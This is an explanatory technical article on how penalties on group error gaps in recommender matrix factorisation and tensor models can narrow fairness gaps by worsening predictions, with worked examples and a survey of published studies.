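# Fairness penalties and accuracy in collaborative filtering and tensor models: when equalising group error makes predictions worse

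## Factor models, group errors and levelling down

A recommender system predicts how much a person will like things they have not yet tried, such as films, songs or university courses, and ranks them by that prediction. The predictions are often better for some groups of people than for others, which many researchers regard as unfair. One common goal is to give different groups of users recommendations of similar quality, which *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) lists among the meanings of group fairness.

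A recommendation method can have a smaller gap between groups and still give both groups worse recommendations. In *Investigating Potential Factors Associated with Gender Discrimination in Collaborative Recommender Systems* (2020), Mansoury, Dehpanah and colleagues compared four methods on MovieLens 1M, a public collection of about a million film ratings. They measured precision, the share of ten recommended films that matched the user's choices in data kept for testing. With a method that looks for users with similar tastes, precision was 0.235 for men and 0.162 for women, a difference of 0.073. With SVD++, a method based on learned vectors, the difference was about half as large, at 0.038, but precision was lower for both groups, at 0.133 for men and 0.095 for women. Mansoury and colleagues nevertheless described SVD++ as the fairest of the four.

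Engineers who want to close a gap in prediction error between men and women often add a penalty to the model's training objective. Like SVD++, which was not designed to close such a gap, the penalty can shrink it by making predictions worse. Philosophers and lawyers call equality achieved this way levelling down.

### Predicting ratings from learned vectors

Collaborative filtering predicts one person's preferences from the past behaviour of many people. If many people who liked one film also liked another, the system can recommend the second to someone who has seen only the first. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) contrasts this with content filtering, which instead needs a description of every item. At the radio service Pandora, for example, trained analysts scored each song on hundreds of musical characteristics.

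A latent factor model does this by giving each user and each item a short list of learned numbers, or vector. Matrix factorisation is the standard version. The ratings form a large table, or matrix, with a row for each user and a column for each item. Most cells are empty, since hardly anyone rates more than a small part of the catalogue. The model fills an empty cell with the prediction

$$\hat r_{ui} = \mu + b_u + b_i + p_u \cdot q_i$$

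Here μ is the average of all ratings, $b_u$ is how far user u tends to rate above or below that average, and $b_i$ is the corresponding offset for item i. The last term multiplies the user's vector $p_u$ and the item's vector $q_i$ entry by entry and adds up the results.

Koren and colleagues give the example of Joe, a critical viewer who rates films 0.3 stars below average, and *Titanic*, which viewers rate 0.5 stars above average. If the average is 3.7 stars, the offsets alone give 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9. If, to use invented numbers, Joe's vector is (0.5, −1.0) and the film's is (0.4, 0.8), their dot product is 0.5 × 0.4 + (−1.0) × 0.8 = −0.6, and the prediction drops to 3.3 stars.

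Real models use longer vectors, often of 20 to 100 numbers, whose meanings aren't set in advance. Some of the numbers are easy to interpret. In a model trained only on Netflix ratings, Koren and colleagues found a factor that resembled gender, with lowbrow comedies and horror films for a male or adolescent audience at one end and dramas and comedies with serious undertones and strong female leads at the other.

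Training searches for the vectors and offsets that bring the predictions close to the known ratings. The usual objective is to minimise

$$\sum_{(u,i)\in K}\left[(r_{ui}-\hat r_{ui})^2+\beta\left(\|p_u\|^2+\|q_i\|^2+b_u^2+b_i^2\right)\right]$$

where K is the set of known ratings. The first part is the squared error, under which one miss of two stars costs as much as four misses of one star. The second part is ordinary regularisation, a charge for large numbers in the vectors and offsets, and β sets the size of the charge. (Koren and colleagues write λ for β. Below, λ always means the weight on a fairness penalty.) Without regularisation, a model with 50 numbers for a user who has rated five films could match those five ratings exactly and still predict the sixth badly. This is overfitting. Regularisation keeps the predictions for such a user near the averages until more ratings arrive. That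 is sensible caution, but it also means that people with few ratings get less personal predictions.

A model can fit its training ratings too closely, so researchers judge it on held-out data, which are entries kept out of training. Yao and Huang (2017), in *Beyond Parity*, for instance, randomly split a set of film ratings into training and test sets five times and averaged the test results. A fairness penalty acts on the training entries, but users care about the error on new cases, so the group errors below are measured on held-out data.

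### Adding a third dimension

A table of ratings has two dimensions, but much data has more. People's taste in music changes with the season, for example, so a service may want to record when each user listened to each artist. The textbook chapter *Tensors and Their Subparts* defines a tensor as an array with any number of dimensions, so a matrix is a tensor with two. Tensor completion is the task of predicting a tensor's missing entries from the observed ones. *Improving Group Fairness in Tensor Completion via Imbalance Mitigating Entity Augmentation* (Ahn, Jang and Papalexakis, 2025) uses a tensor of LastFM listening data covering 853 users, 2,964 artists and 1,586 points in time. Of its roughly four billion cells, 143,107 hold a recorded interaction, or about one in 28,000.

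CP decomposition carries the idea of matrix factorisation over to tensors. Kolda and Bader, in *Tensor Decompositions and Applications*, write the three-way version as

$$x_{ijk}\approx\sum_{r=1}^{R}a_{ir}\,b_{jr}\,c_{kr}$$

In a CP model, listener i, artist j and month k each have a vector of length R. The model predicts an entry by multiplying the three vectors element by element and adding up the R products. CP stands for CANDECOMP and PARAFAC, names that psychometricians gave the method in 1970, though Hitchcock had proposed the underlying idea in 1927.

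An invented example shows how the third vector changes the prediction. Let R be 2, and let the listener's vector be (2, 1) and the artist's (0.5, 3). If June's vector is (2, 0.1), the model predicts 2 × 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 3 × 0.1 = 2.3 plays in June. If December's vector is (0.5, 1), it predicts 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 1 × 3 × 1 = 3.5 plays in December. The listener's and artist's vectors are the same in both months, but December's vector gives more weight to the second pattern, which might correspond to Christmas songs.

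The number R is the model's rank, which the modeller chooses. (The rank of a tensor itself is the smallest number of components that reproduces it exactly.) Ahn and colleagues set R to 10, so the model must represent every user's behaviour as a mixture of the same ten patterns. Groups with different tastes can therefore compete for the limited rank. Ahn and colleagues also test a model called CoSTCo, which replaces the sum of products with a neural network. Group errors have the same meaning in both models.

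### Group errors and the gap between them

Suppose each entry in a data set belongs to either group A or group B. Group A's error, $E_A$, is the average prediction error over its held-out entries, and $E_B$ is the same average for group B. The error on a single entry can be the squared or absolute difference between the prediction and the true value.

Overall error is the average over all entries. If group A has $N_A$ entries and group B has $N_B$, then the errors of group A add up to $N_A E_A$ and those of group B to $N_B E_B$, so that

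$$E=\frac{N_A E_A+N_B E_B}{N_A+N_B}=w_A E_A+w_B E_B$$

where $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the groups' shares of the data. Overall error is therefore a weighted mean of the group errors, and the larger group counts for more. If group A supplies 80% of the entries, a reduction of 0.1 in its error lowers the overall error by 0.08. The same reduction for group B lowers it by only 0.02. A model that minimises overall error has four times as much to gain from the majority.

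These are shares of entries, which can differ from shares of users. In the MovieLens data used by Mansoury and colleagues, women made up 28% of users but supplied about 25% of the training ratings, because they had rated fewer films each (115 on average, against 139 for men).

The error gap is the absolute difference $D=|E_A-E_B|$. When the underlying errors are absolute differences too, Ahn and colleagues call this quantity the mean absolute difference of error, or MADE. A gap penalty adds the gap to the training objective, which becomes, apart from ordinary regularisation,

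$$E+\lambda D$$

The penalty weight λ sets how much overall error may rise in exchange for a smaller gap between groups. At λ = 0, the gap has no effect on training. At λ = 2, a change that cuts the gap by 0.1 lowers the objective if it raises overall error by less than 0.2. The formula doesn't specify which group's error should change, or in which direction.

A model may predict less accurately for one group than another for several reasons. The group may have few members, so that the vectors for films or artists mostly reflect other people's tastes. Its members may each have supplied few observations, which leaves their own vectors poorly estimated. *Mitigating Recommendation Biases via Group-Alignment and Global-Uniformity in Representation Learning* (2025) reports that inactive users receive unsatisfactory recommendations for this reason. The group's behaviour may also be harder to fit,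 either because the model is not flexible enough to suit both groups or because the available information predicts one group's outcomes less well. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) separates these last two possibilities mathematically.

These sources often occur together, and differences in the number of users or ratings may not explain the whole gap. The MovieLens data included fewer women than men, and the women had rated fewer films and had slightly more unusual ratings. Yet Mansoury and colleagues found that some methods still gave women less precise recommendations than men who had rated just as many films.

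### Levelling up, transfer and levelling down

In a hypothetical model, group A supplies 80% of the entries and group B supplies 20%. Group A's error is 0.80 and group B's is 1.20, so the gap is 0.40. Retraining the model halves the gap to 0.20. The table gives four ways this could have happened.

| Model | Error, group A | Error, group B | Gap | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
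| Levelling up | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| Transfer | 0.90 | 1.10 | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| Levelling down, mild | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.20 | 1.04 |
| Levelling down, extreme | 1.10 | 1.30 | 0.20 | 1.14 |

In levelling up, the worse-served group's error falls and no other group's error rises. In a transfer, the worse-served group's error falls but the better-served group's error rises. In levelling down, no group's error falls. In the mild form, only the better-served group's error rises, while in the extreme form every group's error rises. With two groups, these are the only ways the gap can narrow, because if the worse-served group's error does not fall, the better-served group's error must rise.

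Each model can be plotted as a point on a graph, with group A's error on the horizontal axis and group B's on the vertical axis. A perfect model would sit at the origin, and models with equal error for the two groups lie on the diagonal. A horizontal and a vertical line through the baseline model divide the graph into four quarters. Models in the lower-left quarter, including its edges, harm neither group, and levelling up means moving into this quarter. A transfer moves the model down and to the right. Extreme levelling down moves it up and to the right, and mild levelling down moves it straight to the right. In the upper-left quarter, group A gains, group B loses and the gap widens.

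The four retrained models lie on one line parallel to the diagonal. Moving along that line raises or lowers both groups' errors together. Members of groups A and B would therefore rank the models in the same order, with levelling up first and extreme levelling down last. The gap between the groups' errors is the same for all four models, so the gap alone cannot distinguish them.

Overall error is a weighted mean of the group errors, so it cannot fall unless at least one group's error falls. A fall therefore rules out levelling down, and a rise rules out levelling up. But a rise is compatible with both a transfer and levelling down, and this ambiguous case is the one that comes up in practice. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) observe in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* that most papers on fairness methods report an accuracy figure and a fairness figure, and treat lower accuracy with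 better fairness as a successful trade. In their own experiments on photographs of celebrities, a stronger fairness penalty narrowed the gap and reduced overall accuracy, as a trade would, but it also reduced accuracy for the worst-served group.

Even exact figures for the gap and the overall error can fail to show whether a model has levelled down. Suppose that retraining cuts group B's error by more than a quarter, to 0.88, so that group A now has the higher error, at 1.08. The gap is 0.20 and the overall error is 1.04, exactly as in the row for mild levelling down.

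A reader who knows the groups' shares, and which group does worse, can calculate the two group errors from the gap and the overall error if both figures use the same measure of error. Ahn and colleagues report overall error in squared differences and the gap in absolute differences, so the calculation does not work with their figures. They do state that their own method, which creates synthetic entries for users, lowered both groups' errors, while the competing methods narrowed the gap by raising both.

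In economists' terms, a pair of group errors is Pareto-efficient when no available model could lower either error without raising the other. Here, as in the work of Zietlow and colleagues, the term applies only to trade-offs between groups, though some papers use it for trade-offs between overall accuracy and a fairness score. Levelling down is never Pareto-efficient as long as the baseline model remains available, because going back to the baseline would lower at least one group's error without raising the other's.

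A transfer is harder to judge. The transfer in the table is inefficient if engineers could have reached the levelling-up model, which has lower errors for both groups. If they could not, it may give group B the lowest error possible for that increase in group A's error. A transfer can also include some levelling down. If a model with errors of 0.85 and 1.10 was available, then raising group A's error from 0.85 to 0.90 shrank the gap without helping group B.

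In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) object on ethical grounds to losses of this kind, which harm a better-served group without helping a worse-served one. They argue that these harms are avoidable, and their objection applies even where the worse-served group has gained from other changes to the model.

One practical response is to compare each group with its own baseline as well as with the other group. *Yielding Fairness* (2026), a paper on ranking, does this for objections to a system's decisions. The difference between groups can shrink because objections increase in the group that had fewer, so the paper looks for policies that do not raise any group's level of objections. For prediction errors, the same condition would accept the levelling-up model in the table and reject the other three.

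## Penalties on the error gap in matrix factorisation

In 2010, women earned only 18% of bachelor's degrees in computer science. A course recommender trained on past students' ratings would therefore learn about computing courses mostly from men, and it might underestimate how much a woman would enjoy one. Yao and Huang used this example to argue for penalising differences between groups' prediction errors in matrix factorisation. Kamishima and colleagues had earlier penalised differences between groups' average predictions, but tastes can differ by gender, and a model that predicts equal averages for groups with different tastes must get some ratings wrong. In the MovieLens data, for instance, women gave musicals 3.79 stars on average and men 3.58.

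### Measures of unequal error

Yao and Huang proposed four measures, all of which start from the average error on a single item. For item j, let $s_{Bj}$ be the average prediction for the members of group B who rated it, minus the average of their actual ratings. A positive value means that the model overestimates how much group B likes the item. Let $s_{Aj}$ be the same quantity for group A. Value unfairness is the average difference between the two over all n items:

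$$U_{\text{val}}=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left|s_{Bj}-s_{Aj}\right|$$

It is large when, for example, the model overestimates men's interest in engineering courses and underestimates women's. Absolute unfairness ignores the direction of the errors and compares only their size:

$$U_{\text{abs}}=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big|\,|s_{Bj}|-|s_{Aj}|\,\Big|$$

Underestimation and overestimation unfairness each count errors in one direction only:

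$$U_{\text{under}}=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big|\max(0,-s_{Bj})-\max(0,-s_{Aj})\Big|$$

$$U_{\text{over}}=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big|\max(0,s_{Bj})-\max(0,s_{Aj})\Big|$$

Underestimation matters most where a missed recommendation is harmful, as when a strong student never hears of a course she would excel in. Overestimation matters more where people spend a long time assessing each suggestion. For comparison, Yao and Huang also computed non-parity, which is based on Kamishima's penalty. Non-parity is the absolute difference between the groups' average predictions, $U_{\text{par}}=|\bar y_B-\bar y_A|$, and does not depend on the actual ratings.

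The table shows the measures for one invented course. Both groups' true average rating is 3 stars, except in the last row, where group B's is 4.

| Situation | $s_B$ | $s_A$ | Value | Absolute | Under | Over | Non-parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only B underestimated | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Opposite errors | −0.5 | +0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both underestimated | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
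| B's errors cancel out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accurate, but tastes differ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Absolute unfairness is zero when the model underestimates group B's ratings and overestimates group A's by the same amount, even though group B would then see too little of the course and group A too much. If the model underestimates both groups' ratings by a full star, every measure is zero. A model that underestimates only group B's ratings could therefore reach a perfect fairness score by making group A's predictions worse, which is levelling down.

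The row where errors cancel out shows a different weakness. Suppose the model predicts 2 stars too many for one woman and 2 too few for another, while its predictions for every man are exact. The women's average error is zero, so all four error measures are zero, even though both women's predictions are off by 2 stars. The error gap defined earlier would be 2 stars. Similarly, *Stairway to Fairness* (2025) compares nine measures of fairness for users in recommendation more broadly and reports that group measures often hide unfairness within groups and between individuals.

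Calculating the difference item by item has one advantage over the error gap. If a model predicts poorly for women on managerial jobs and equally poorly for men on administrative ones, the two groups' overall errors can be the same, but the item-level measures still show both differences.

The formulas also imply that value unfairness is the sum of underestimation and overestimation unfairness, so a penalty on value unfairness acts on both. (The published scores for the simulated data roughly obey this rule. Those for MovieLens do not, so Yao and Huang may have computed some of them in a slightly different way.)

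### Simulated course ratings

Yao and Huang simulated 400 students and 300 courses to find out where such unfairness comes from. The students were women or men who did or did not enjoy STEM subjects (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). The courses were STEM courses, courses that appeal to most women, and courses that appeal to most men. A rating was +1 if the student liked the course and −1 otherwise.

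The table gives the percentages for the three kinds of course in the order women's, STEM and men's.

| Student type | Chance of liking a course | Chance of rating it, unequal setting | Share of students, unequal setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who don't enjoy STEM | 80 / 20 / 20 | 60 / 20 / 10 | 40% |
| Women who enjoy STEM | 80 / 80 / 20 | 30 / 40 / 20 | 10% |
| Men who enjoy STEM | 20 / 80 / 80 | 10 / 30 / 50 | 40% |
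| Men who don't enjoy STEM | 20 / 20 / 80 | 5 / 50 / 35 | 10% |

In the equal setting, each type made up a quarter of the students, and every student had a 40% chance of rating any course. Women were half of the students in both settings, but the mix of types within each gender changed, so the students at risk of poor predictions were the women who enjoy STEM and the men who don't. The simulated students always reported their preferences truthfully.

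Yao and Huang trained ordinary matrix factorisation on the observed ratings and tested it on the rest. Unequal observation alone raised all four error measures above their level in the equal setting, unequal populations alone raised them more, and the two together raised them most. Overall error followed the same order. Non-parity, however, rose sharply with unequal observation but hardly responded to unequal populations. A group can thus receive worse predictions even when nobody's ratings are biased, because of who is in the data and what they rated.

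### What the penalties achieved

Yao and Huang then added each measure in turn to the training objective, with a penalty weight of 1. They smoothed the penalty by squaring any difference smaller than 1, which makes it easier to minimise. These are the results on simulated data with both kinds of inequality, where error means average squared error on unobserved ratings:

| Penalty | Error | Value | Absolute | Under | Over | Non-parity |
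|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.317 | 0.649 | 0.443 | 0.107 | 0.544 | 0.362 |
| Value | 0.130 | 0.245 | 0.177 | 0.063 | 0.199 | 0.324 |
| Absolute | 0.205 | 0.535 | 0.267 | 0.135 | 0.400 | 0.294 |
| Underestimation | 0.269 | 0.512 | 0.401 | 0.060 | 0.456 | 0.357 |
| Overestimation | 0.130 | 0.296 | 0.172 | 0.074 | 0.228 | 0.321 |
| Non-parity | 0.324 | 0.697 | 0.453 | 0.124 | 0.573 | 0.251 |

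The value penalty cut value unfairness by more than 60% and the error by more than half. Fairness and accuracy improved together partly because of how the simulation was designed. The test compared each prediction with the student's expected rating, which was always 0.6 or −0.6. Yao and Huang used vectors of two numbers, which are enough to reproduce all of these expected ratings exactly. A model with no error for anyone was therefore possible in principle, so neither women nor men had to lose accuracy for the other group to gain it.

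The unpenalised model was also weak. Its squared error of 0.317 was only 12% lower than the 0.36 that a model would get by predicting 0 for every student and every course. Adding a penalty cannot improve on the best possible fit to the training ratings, so the penalty must have helped in another way. It may have reduced overfitting, or it may have helped training, since Yao and Huang stopped every model after 250 steps. The experiment shows that a gap penalty can make a poor model more accurate, but it is little evidence of how the penalty would affect a good one.

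The penalties had much smaller effects on real ratings. Yao and Huang selected MovieLens films from five genres that men and women rate differently or with different frequency, and kept users who had rated at least 50 of them. This left 2,953 users and 1,006 films. The value penalty reduced value unfairness by about 5%, from 0.234 to 0.223, while squared error went from 0.887 to 0.886. The absolute penalty reduced absolute unfairness only from 0.126 to 0.124.

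The light penalty is one likely reason for the small effect. A difference of 0.23 stars, once squared, adds only about 0.05 to the training objective, compared with a squared error of almost 0.9. Yao and Huang did not vary the penalty weight, so their results don't show how much accuracy would have fallen if the gap had been reduced further.

They also did not publish the error for each group. In the simulation, the fall in overall error rules out levelling down, but one group's predictions could still have become worse. On MovieLens, overall error was stable, so there can have been little levelling down, but error could easily have shifted from one group to the other unnoticed. For example, if women supply a quarter of the ratings, their error could rise by 0.03 while men's fell by 0.01 without changing overall error. The error gap may not even have shrunk, since value unfairness measures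 something else.

Reducing one kind of unfairness sometimes increased another. In the simulation, the absolute penalty raised underestimation unfairness from 0.107 to 0.135, and the non-parity penalty raised every score except non-parity. The value and overestimation penalties both reduced absolute unfairness more than the absolute penalty did. On MovieLens, the underestimation penalty raised non-parity from 0.036 to 0.058. Yao and Huang concluded that practitioners must decide which kind of unfairness matters most in their application.

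They also warned that when ratings are especially sparse, fairness on the training data does not always carry over to held-out ratings. If one group has given each item only a few ratings, the model can match that group's average in training without learning anything about its tastes. This seriously limits a method meant to help groups with little data, and the problem is worse for sparse tensors.

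The survey *Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2023) describes a later method by Yao and Huang, published in 2021, that aims to improve recommendations for disadvantaged users by adjusting the regularisation for each user. Yao's dissertation, *Evaluating, Understanding, and Mitigating Unfairness in Recommender Systems*, explains that the method learns these settings to counter four biases in the training data that raise a subgroup's error. It therefore acts on the causes of the error, whereas a gap penalty acts only on the difference in error between groups.

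### Repeating and generalising the method

Dickens, Singh and Getoor (2020), in *HYPERFAIR*, tested the value penalty again on the same selection of MovieLens films. They trained for 500 steps and reported the root mean squared error in stars. The penalty raised this error from 0.945 to 0.950 and lowered value unfairness from 0.349 to 0.343. The reduction in unfairness was less than 2%, no larger than the variation between test runs.

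Much of the unfairness score may be noise that no penalty could remove. Dickens and colleagues had about 450,000 ratings of 1,000 films and split them into five parts for testing, which gives about 90 test ratings per film. If a quarter of these came from women, the women's average error on a typical film would be based on about 22 ratings. Individual predictions are off by about 0.95 stars, so the two groups' averages would differ by nearly 0.19 stars by chance alone, even if the model treated women and men identically. Films with few ratings would raise this figure. The simulation avoided this problem because it compared predictions with expected ratings, which contain no noise.

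Dickens and colleagues also built their own recommender, HyperFair, which combines the predictions of several models with weighted rules, such as the rule that people who agreed in the past will probably agree again. It looks for the set of predictions that breaks these rules least, and a fairness measure can be added as another weighted rule. On this data, HyperFair without a fairness rule had an error of 0.931 and value unfairness of 0.330, so it was both more accurate and fairer than matrix factorisation with the value penalty. Adding the value rule improved neither figure (0.932 and 0.333).

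Dickens and colleagues also applied the value rule to the output of another factor model, increasing the rule's weight in steps from 0 to 10,000. Value unfairness did not improve at first, but it fell over part of the range. They suspect that poor estimates caused the initial lack of improvement. The system does not have the true ratings when it makes predictions, so the rule relies on each group's average in the training data, which may be inaccurate.

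The method also extends beyond ratings. Buet-Golfouse and Utyagulov (2022), in *Towards Fair Unsupervised Learning*, consider generalised low-rank models, a family that includes matrix factorisation as well as common methods for compressing and clustering data. One of the objectives they describe is

$$\sum_{k}w_kE_k+\lambda\sum_{k,k'}d(E_k,E_{k'})$$

where $w_k$ is the weight on group k's error $E_k$, and d is a measure of distance such as the absolute difference. With two groups, this is the gap penalty from the previous section, except that the sum counts the pair twice. For many groups, they suggest comparing each group's error with the overall average instead, which requires fewer comparisons.

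Unlike Yao and Huang's measures, this penalty acts directly on group error, so individual errors in opposite directions cannot cancel out. But Buet-Golfouse and Utyagulov also require that a fair objective never fall when a group's error rises. A large enough penalty weight λ breaks this condition, because raising the better-served group's error can then lower the objective by narrowing the gap.

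The two researchers do not test the penalty in their main experiments, which use an objective that gives extra weight to the group with the highest loss. The results are still relevant to the warning about sparse ratings. When they clustered people in three data sets on income and credit, a smaller disparity came with a higher average loss on the training data. This pattern did not hold reliably on held-out data, and the model with the smallest disparity in training was not always the best choice.

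### Studies that report results for each group

More recent work on recommendation gives some of the missing figures, though mostly for methods other than the original penalty. Liu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Companion Paper*, compared the most active 5% of users with everyone else. Their method, In-UCDS, matches less active users with similar active ones and penalises differences between their learned vectors. They compared it with UFR, which reorders a trained model's recommendations to reduce the gap. Four models, three data sets and two measures of ranking quality give 24 comparisons with the original recommender.

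UFR reduced the reported gap between active and less active users in all 24 comparisons. In 14 of them, recommendations improved for less active users but became worse for active users. In the other 10, they became worse for both groups. With In-UCDS, recommendations improved for less active users in all 24 comparisons and became worse for active users in only 8.

These counts are somewhat uncertain because the published figures are inconsistent. The reported gaps do not equal the differences between the group scores, and in 5 of the 10 cases where UFR harmed both groups, that difference grew. Some overall scores are also lower than both group scores, which is impossible for an average of the two. Still, if the group scores are right, a shrinking gap was a poor indicator of whether either group had benefited.

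Studies of another penalty show that an overall score can hide large losses for one group. Kheya, Bouadjenek and Aryal (2025), in *Unmasking Gender Bias in Recommendation Systems and Enhancing Category-Aware Fairness*, penalised differences between the shares of each genre in men's and women's recommendations, and reported much better fairness without a substantial loss of overall performance. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *Hidden Disparities in Ranking*, rebuilt the method, which they call CatFAIR, with matrix factorisation on MovieLens, but measured how well it served women and men within each genre. CatFAIR closed the gaps in romance and children's films by making women's recommendations worse. In romance, it halved women's utility, a score based on how near the top of the list it placed the films they later rated.

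CatFAIR penalises what the system recommends regardless of whether people want it, a weakness Yao and Huang had criticised in non-parity. Romance made up 40% of the films that women went on to rate, against 28% for men, so equal shares of romance suit women badly. Taturyan and colleagues found the smallest gap at the lowest penalty weight they tried, and higher weights only reduced the quality of the recommendations.

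Taturyan and colleagues also simulated a job site with 8,000 users, on which women and men had the same interests but the records omitted some of women's interest in managerial jobs and some of men's in administrative ones. As in the simulated course data, a perfect system would have served both groups equally well, but this time closing the gaps made recommendations worse for both. They were choosing among mixtures of ranking methods that had already been trained. None of these could recover the missing interests, so they could equalise the groups only by moving towards listing jobs at random.

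To remedy this, they set a target for recommendation quality in each category as well as a limit on the gap. On MovieLens, with targets at 90% of the original quality, their method narrowed the gap in every genre and changed recommendation quality in each genre by less than 10%. Without the targets, the method reached the same overall quality and the same largest gap, but recommendation quality for the less-served group fell much more in the worst-affected genre.

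## How a gap penalty can raise every group's error

No better ranking was available on the simulated job site, but a gap penalty can harm both groups even when better models exist. One cause is that, with a large enough penalty weight, raising the better-served group's error lowers the objective. Another cause appears only on new data. If a model fits its training entries almost perfectly, there is hardly any training gap left to penalise, and the gap on held-out data may then shrink only because predictions have become worse for everyone.

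### When a higher error lowers the objective

Suppose group A is the better-served group, so that $E_B>E_A$. The penalised objective can then be rearranged as

$$w_AE_A+w_BE_B+\lambda(E_B-E_A)=(w_A-\lambda)E_A+(w_B+\lambda)E_B$$

The penalty moves weight from group A's error to group B's. If group A supplies 80% of the entries and λ is 0.3, both errors get a weight of 0.5, as if the groups were the same size. At λ = 0.8, group A's error has zero weight. Above 0.8 its weight is negative, so the objective improves when predictions for group A get worse, even if group B gains nothing. At λ = 1, a rise of 0.1 in group A's error lowers the objective by 0.02.

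A small enough penalty weight prevents this. If group B were better served, the weights on the two groups' errors would be $w_A+\lambda$ and $w_B-\lambda$. When λ is below both groups' shares, all of these weights are positive, so lowering one group's error without raising the other's always lowers the objective. Any model that minimises the objective is therefore Pareto-efficient.

The guarantee depends on the smaller share because either group can have the lower error. Suppose groups A and B have shares of 0.8 and 0.2, and the penalty weight is 0.5. A model with an error of 1.0 for both groups has an objective of 1.0. A second model keeps group A's error at 1.0 and cuts group B's to 0.4, which lowers overall error to 0.88. But the gap of 0.6 adds a penalty of 0.3, so the objective is 1.18 and training would favour the first model. If a minority supplies 5% of the data, the guarantee covers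 only penalty weights below 0.05, although when the majority has the lower error, the penalty starts to favour raising that error only at weights above 0.95.

*Fairness risk measures* (Williamson and Menon, 2019) uses a more general version of this condition, which comes from research on financial risk. An objective that adds a measure of the spread between group losses to the average loss never falls when losses rise, provided that the added term never exceeds the worst group's loss minus the average loss. With two groups, and group B worse off, that difference is $w_A(E_B-E_A)$, so a penalty of $\lambda(E_B-E_A)$ meets the condition only if λ is at most $w_A$. If group A is worse off, the limit is $w_B$, so λ can be no larger than the smaller group's share.

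Below that limit, engineers could often get the same result by weighting the groups directly. Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026), in *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization*, cite a standard result that minimising a weighted sum of group losses gives a Pareto-efficient model under mild conditions. If the group losses are convex (roughly, training has no false minima) and at least one is strictly convex, then some choice of weights will also produce any given efficient model, or come as close to it as desired. Factor models multiply learned numbers together, so their losses are not convex, and weighted sums may miss some of their efficient models.

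Tanji and colleagues also tested a fairness penalty on logistic regression, a simple method for yes-or-no predictions, which they trained to predict employment on three samples of US census data. They plotted the losses for men and women as they varied the penalty weight. On all three samples, the penalised models moved well away from the curve of efficient models. The penalty used a measure of individual fairness, so the threshold derived above does not apply.

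An earlier proof, in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (Hu and Chen, 2019), concerns limits on unfairness instead of penalties. Hu and Chen studied support vector machines, which draw a boundary between two classes, such as people who will and will not receive a loan. They measured each group's welfare by the number of its members who received the favourable decision. They proved that whenever a limit on the difference between groups affects the result, the limit can be tightened in a way that leaves neither group better off. In some cases, a tighter limit leaves both groups worse off.

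### A worked example

Consider an invented model with one adjustable setting, t. The group errors are

$$E_A=0.10+0.1t^2,\qquad E_B=0.40+0.1(t-1)^2$$

Group A's error is lowest at t = 0, and group B's is lowest at t = 1. Between these values, changing t lowers one group's error and raises the other's. Raising t above 1 increases both errors, but group A's increases faster, so the gap continues to shrink.

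Let group A supply 80% of the data and group B 20%. While group B has the higher error, the slope of the penalised objective is

$$0.2\left[(0.8-\lambda)t+(0.2+\lambda)(t-1)\right]=0.2\,(t-0.2-\lambda)$$

which is zero at t = 0.2 + λ. The best setting therefore rises steadily with the penalty weight until the two errors meet at t = 2, when λ is 1.8. Any larger weight leaves it there.

| Penalty weight λ | Setting t | Error, group A | Error, group B | Gap | Overall error |
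|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.104 | 0.464 | 0.360 | 0.176 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.136 | 0.416 | 0.280 | 0.192 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.240 |
| 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.296 | 0.416 | 0.120 | 0.320 |
| 1.6 | 1.8 | 0.424 | 0.464 | 0.040 | 0.432 |
| 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |

Raising λ to 0.8 lowers group B's error but raises group A's. Beyond 0.8, each increase raises both errors. At λ = 1.6, group B's error is back to its value without the penalty, while group A's has quadrupled. Beyond 1.6, both errors are higher than with no penalty.

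The gap gives no sign of these changes. It falls by 0.08 for every increase of 0.4 in λ, both before and after the threshold, and overall error rises throughout. Comparing the group errors with the baseline would not reveal the waste at λ = 1.2 either, since group B's error is still below its original 0.464. The waste is visible only in comparison with λ = 0.4, where group B has the same error and group A's is less than half as large. (The inputs here are group-skewed: even the setting that is best for group B serves group A better, so no efficient setting gives them equal errors.)

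In this example one setting controls both errors, but a factor model can raise group A's training error alone by shrinking the vectors of group A's users towards zero. Predictions for those users then lose most of their personalisation, while predictions for group B stay the same. Ordinary regularisation does not prevent this, because it also pushes vectors towards zero.

This flexibility limits the damage to group B, at least in training. Suppose λ is above both groups' shares and the model can raise either group's error separately. Ignoring regularisation, the two training errors are then equal at the optimum, because otherwise raising the lower one would reduce the objective. The model could equalise them by keeping the baseline predictions for group B and raising group A's error to match. The best solution is at least as good as that, so group B's training error cannot end up above its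 baseline. The penalty alone would therefore produce mild levelling down or a wasteful transfer. Group B's error can rise as well only if something else goes wrong. Training may stop before it reaches the best solution, changes to the shared item vectors may harm both groups, or the predictions may fail on new data.

### Different penalties and changing data

Yao and Huang set their penalty weight to 1, which is larger than any group's share, since the shares sum to 1. But the threshold doesn't apply exactly to their measures, because they use average errors on each item instead of the plain gap, and the accuracy part of the objective uses squared errors.

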